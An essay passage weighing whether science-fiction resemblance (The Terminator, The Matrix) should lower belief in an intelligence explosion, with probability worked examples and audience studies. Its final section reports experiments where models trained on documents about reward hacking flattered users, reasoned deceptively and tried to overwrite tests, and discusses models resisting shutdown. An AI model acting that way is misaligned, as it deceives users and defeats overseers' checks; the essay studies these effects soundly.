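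In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's attempt to find a sensible middle ground "asymmetric bothsidesism". He objected that Amodei was attacking people for speaking too plainly or saying things that might seem weird. The two men are partly talking about different things. Strange language may well provoke the political backlash that worried Amodei, but that doesn't affect whether a claim is true, and a person who rules out everything that sounds strange will sometimes rule out something true.

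### How far a resemblance should lower a belief

Resemblance to a film is evidence against a claim only if, among claims in circulation, false ones resemble films more often than true ones do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bold claims about technology are true, and 10% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones resemble a well-known film.

- True claims that resemble a film: 10% × 200 = 20
- False claims that resemble a film: 20% × 800 = 160
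- Chance that a film-like claim is true: 20 ÷ 180 = 11%

So someone who gave a claim a 20% chance and then learned only that it resembled a film should lower the estimate to 11%. The next table shows how this figure changes with the assumption.

| How often film-like claims circulate when false, compared with when true | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 33% |
| Equally often | 20% |
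| Twice as often | 11% |
| Five times as often | 5% |
| Ten times as often | 2% |

Nobody knows which row is right. To find out, somebody would have to collect many technological predictions, sort them by how much they resembled popular stories, and see how they turned out.

There is a good argument for the lower rows. An exciting false claim can keep circulating just because people enjoy repeating it, while a dull one is soon forgotten. But writers also borrow from science, and the threats they pick are sometimes real. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and the following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Dismissing his idea because it came from a novel would have been a serious mistake.

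The adjustment also matters less as you learn more. A used-car dealer's bad reputation is a good reason to be suspicious of a car, but it matters very little once a mechanic you trust has taken the engine apart. Similarly, resemblance to a film may be useful to someone who knows nothing else about the intelligence explosion, but it adds little for someone who has looked at the estimates of returns to AI research, the shortage of computing power and the measurements from inside AI companies.

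Geraci's argument can still add something, because the researchers might be biased. People who find the idea of an intelligence explosion thrilling are more likely to spend years studying it, and some of the estimates depend on their judgement. Forethought, for example, adjusted its figures for the returns to AI research upwards and then downwards for reasons that it couldn't measure. Geraci's argument is a reason to check such adjustments with extra care, but we can't tell from it whether they are wrong, or in which direction.

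A belief of 11% also doesn't justify ignoring the subject. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was replying to commentators who had dismissed the existential risks of AI, including critics in *The Washington Post* who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

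Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. One NASA manager said he was appalled by their recommendation to delay the launch, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price concludes that people often attack the messenger when they dislike the message, and that a well-run organisation ignores such attacks unless they bear on how credible the advice is.

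Price suggests commercial flying, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude standard for acceptable risk. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 11%, and the chance of catastrophe if it happens is 30%, as in the invented example used earlier. The chance of catastrophe by that route is then about 3%, more than 300,000 times Price's standard.

One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, any sufficiently horrible story will deserve our attention. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but a sceptic who has read Geraci will doubt those probabilities. Price's principle is a better reason to examine the argument than to believe it. It is compatible with Thorstad's demand for very strong evidence, because we can require strong evidence both before we believe in an intelligence explosion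 and before we stop checking for one.

### Why a film is not a forecast

The opposite mistake is to treat the film as if it had happened. Yudkowsky complained about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

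Yudkowsky thought that these people treated *The Terminator* as a historical case from somewhere rather like Earth, even though they didn't believe the films. Nobody who had seen *Terminator 2* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. But if someone said "suppose we build a very smart AI", they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were asking about a real event on Alpha Centauri.

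Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, someone mentioned that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had such a connection and didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

He distrusts stories as forecasts mainly because they contain no probabilities. A forecaster can give a weapon a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to put one of them in the hero's hand. A novelist also can't write "I don't know" in the middle of a battle. The finished story contains hundreds of such choices, and because it has a short title, we tend to think of them as a single thing.

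Starting from a film also skips most of the evidence needed to single out that future. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If it takes a hundred bits to pick out a future as specific as *The Matrix*, the first ninety-eight narrow an astronomical number of futures down to about four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* assumes the possibilities have already been narrowed that far, without having any of the evidence needed to do so.

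This is a strong argument against using the plot as evidence, though Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices deserve some weight if they reflect what the author expects. Vinge was a computer scientist who also wrote non-fiction about superhuman intelligence, so his novels might tell us something about what one informed person thought. James Cameron, by contrast, needed a frightening opponent and a reason for a chase. The technical adviser on *Terminator 2* helped make Skynet sound plausible, which is very different from estimating how likely it was.

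In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described a related error that he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of those that make good stories. He suggested that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning and with nothing replacing it because this "wouldn't be much fun to watch", even though it may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots.

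Correcting for the bias can make the future look more dangerous. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a robot war that people might win, and a 1% chance to a quiet extinction that nobody sees coming. After correcting for the bias, they might lower the first figure to 2% and raise the second to 5%. They would then worry less about anything resembling the film, but their total estimate would have risen from 5% to 7%. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom thought the correction might well raise the total.

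Bostrom didn't say how large the bias is, and his argument can also be used against his own later work. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic in the arts and humanities observes that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark have written books full of wonderful stories about superintelligence. The stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk. If that is right, allowing for good-story bias should make us more sceptical of a sudden takeover by one brilliant machine. Because a gradual loss of control would make a dull film, we should also be less inclined to overlook the possibility that it happens through taxes, jobs and elections.

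### Doubting the plot and doubting one claim

A story becomes less likely with every detail the writer adds. Take five details from the films: the military builds the dangerous AI, it becomes self-aware, it attacks within a month, it uses nuclear missiles, and it builds robot soldiers. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of coming true and that they are independent. The chance that all five come true is

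½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%.

It is therefore quite safe to say that the future won't be like *The Terminator*. But this doesn't make any single detail less likely, and each still has a 50% chance. With the same numbers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five comes true. The intelligence explosion depends on AI systems doing AI research, which isn't one of the five.

The details of a real future wouldn't be independent. For example, an AI built by the military would be more likely to have access to missiles. If the first detail had a 50% chance, and each of the others had an 80% chance if the earlier ones came true, the chance of all five would be about 20%. The chance of all five could never be higher than the chance of the least likely detail.

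Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true, but people often judge it more likely because the details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required both the break and an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break seem more likely.

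The same rule applies to scenarios that researchers write, such as *AI 2027*. A critic who shows that one month of the story is implausible makes the story less credible but may not weaken the general claim behind it. Readers convinced by the story should also ask which parts of it the argument needs.

Sceptics can fairly apply the rule to the argument for catastrophe as well. In the earlier invented example, an intelligence explosion had a 30% chance, misaligned AI a 50% chance, and a failure to stop it in time a 60% chance. Together they gave 9%, which is lower than any of the three. But this is the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and a film also shows only one. The total probability is higher because it includes other routes, such as a gradual loss of control.

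### What stories do to audiences

Even if a film is poor evidence, it could still change what people believe. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" and use images from films, and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. According to Project Ploughshares' *The 'Black Mirror' spectre and autonomous weapons*, people also often use the *Terminator* scenario to dismiss serious questions about how much control humans will have over new weapons.

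The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the first of these ideas in an experiment published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, which they also summarised on the website Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" in only some versions of the questions. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered that question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

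Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter concluded that people opposed the weapons mainly because they had real worries about them.

The finding about heavy viewers is harder to interpret because people choose which films to watch, and those who dislike military robots for other reasons may also watch more science fiction. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the study varied the order of the questions experimentally, but the effect appeared in only a small part of the sample. The experiment also measured only the effect of mentioning films, not how forty years of exposure to *Terminator* imagery has affected everyone.

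In the spring of 2020, a larger survey asked 1,222 people in the United States more directly about their beliefs (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*). About 35% thought that the *Terminator* films portrayed AI realistically, and 49% thought that they didn't. Only 19% said that AI could take over the world, while 51% said that it could replace human jobs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

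Nader and colleagues did find a link between believing AI could take over the world and finding entertainment about AI in general realistic. Of those who thought it realistic, 24% said AI could take over, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. They report the relationship as statistically significant, but a gap of that size between those two groups could easily be chance, so the significance probably depends on the many people who had no opinion either way. The people who found the entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI. Among those who took a side, 83% were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic.

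A University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults found a similar pattern. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% thought that we should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Perhaps people who like technology watch films about it, even films that show it as dangerous. Neither survey can establish causation, but both make it hard to believe that science fiction simply frightens people away from AI.

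Fiction can have effects that have little to do with its subject. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on stories about dystopian societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in their own government. The finding is relevant to a film whose heroine tries to blow up a computer company, though Jones and Paris weren't studying films about AI.

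Another worry about talk of extinction is that dramatic dangers distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*.

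Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them. The increase was real but small, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Reading about these risks did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looked like distraction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

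The experiments used headlines rather than films, and a few minutes of reading can't reproduce years of news coverage. They also didn't test effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that stories about existential risk could still affect research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about two risks at once, a minister who can pass only one bill has to choose which to address.

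Such stories may not distract people much, but they don't seem to rouse them either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that work. A message's effectiveness doesn't show whether it is true, so an effective slogan about jobs is no better as evidence about an intelligence explosion than a frightening film is.

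### What stories do to AI systems that train on them

Unlike in 1991, stories about AI may now influence AI itself, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including many stories in which AI rebels. Amodei suggested in his January essay that such stories could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so lead it to rebel. He also thought that a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, without reasoning that power would be useful.

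Amodei offered this as a possibility, but there is now experimental evidence for part of it. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used Claude to write two collections of documents, one describing Claude as a system that games its grading and the other describing it as a system that doesn't. Neither collection contained examples of the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model on one of the two collections.

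Models trained on the first collection flattered users more, reasoned deceptively more often and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Training on the second collection left these behaviours unchanged or made them rarer. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the most severe behaviour, though some subtler effects could persist. So a model can behave worse after learning that systems like it behave badly, even if it sees no demonstrations of that behaviour.

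In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text in the first stage of training discussed AI that behaves well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

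This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys of human viewers, because the researchers controlled what the models read. But the models were small by the standards of 2026, and choosing an answer in a test scenario is different from working as an agent for days. The added documents were synthetic text about AI, and nobody trained a model with and without the script of *Terminator 2*. The results make it plausible that fiction contributes to bad behaviour, but they don't measure how much any particular film contributes.

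Stories about AI also make some resemblances harder to interpret. If a model resists being switched off in a test, it may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. Or it may be imitating the AI in a story. Imitation would be just as dangerous if the model controlled something important, because an attack would do the same harm. But it would be easier to fix, because developers could change the stories in the training data.

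None of this affects how fast AI research would accelerate, because the returns to research, the supply of chips and the length of a training run don't depend on the Skynet stories in a model's training data. The stories might change the chance that a fast-improving system is misaligned. Suppose they raised that chance from 50% to 60% in the invented example. The risk of an explosion followed by a catastrophe would rise from 9% to 10.8% (30% × 60% × 60%), but the chance of an explosion would stay at 30%.

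An AI company could test whether stories about rebellious AI lead models to resist being switched off. It could train two otherwise identical models, one with the stories and one without, and compare how often they resist. If both resisted equally often, the stories would probably not be the cause.
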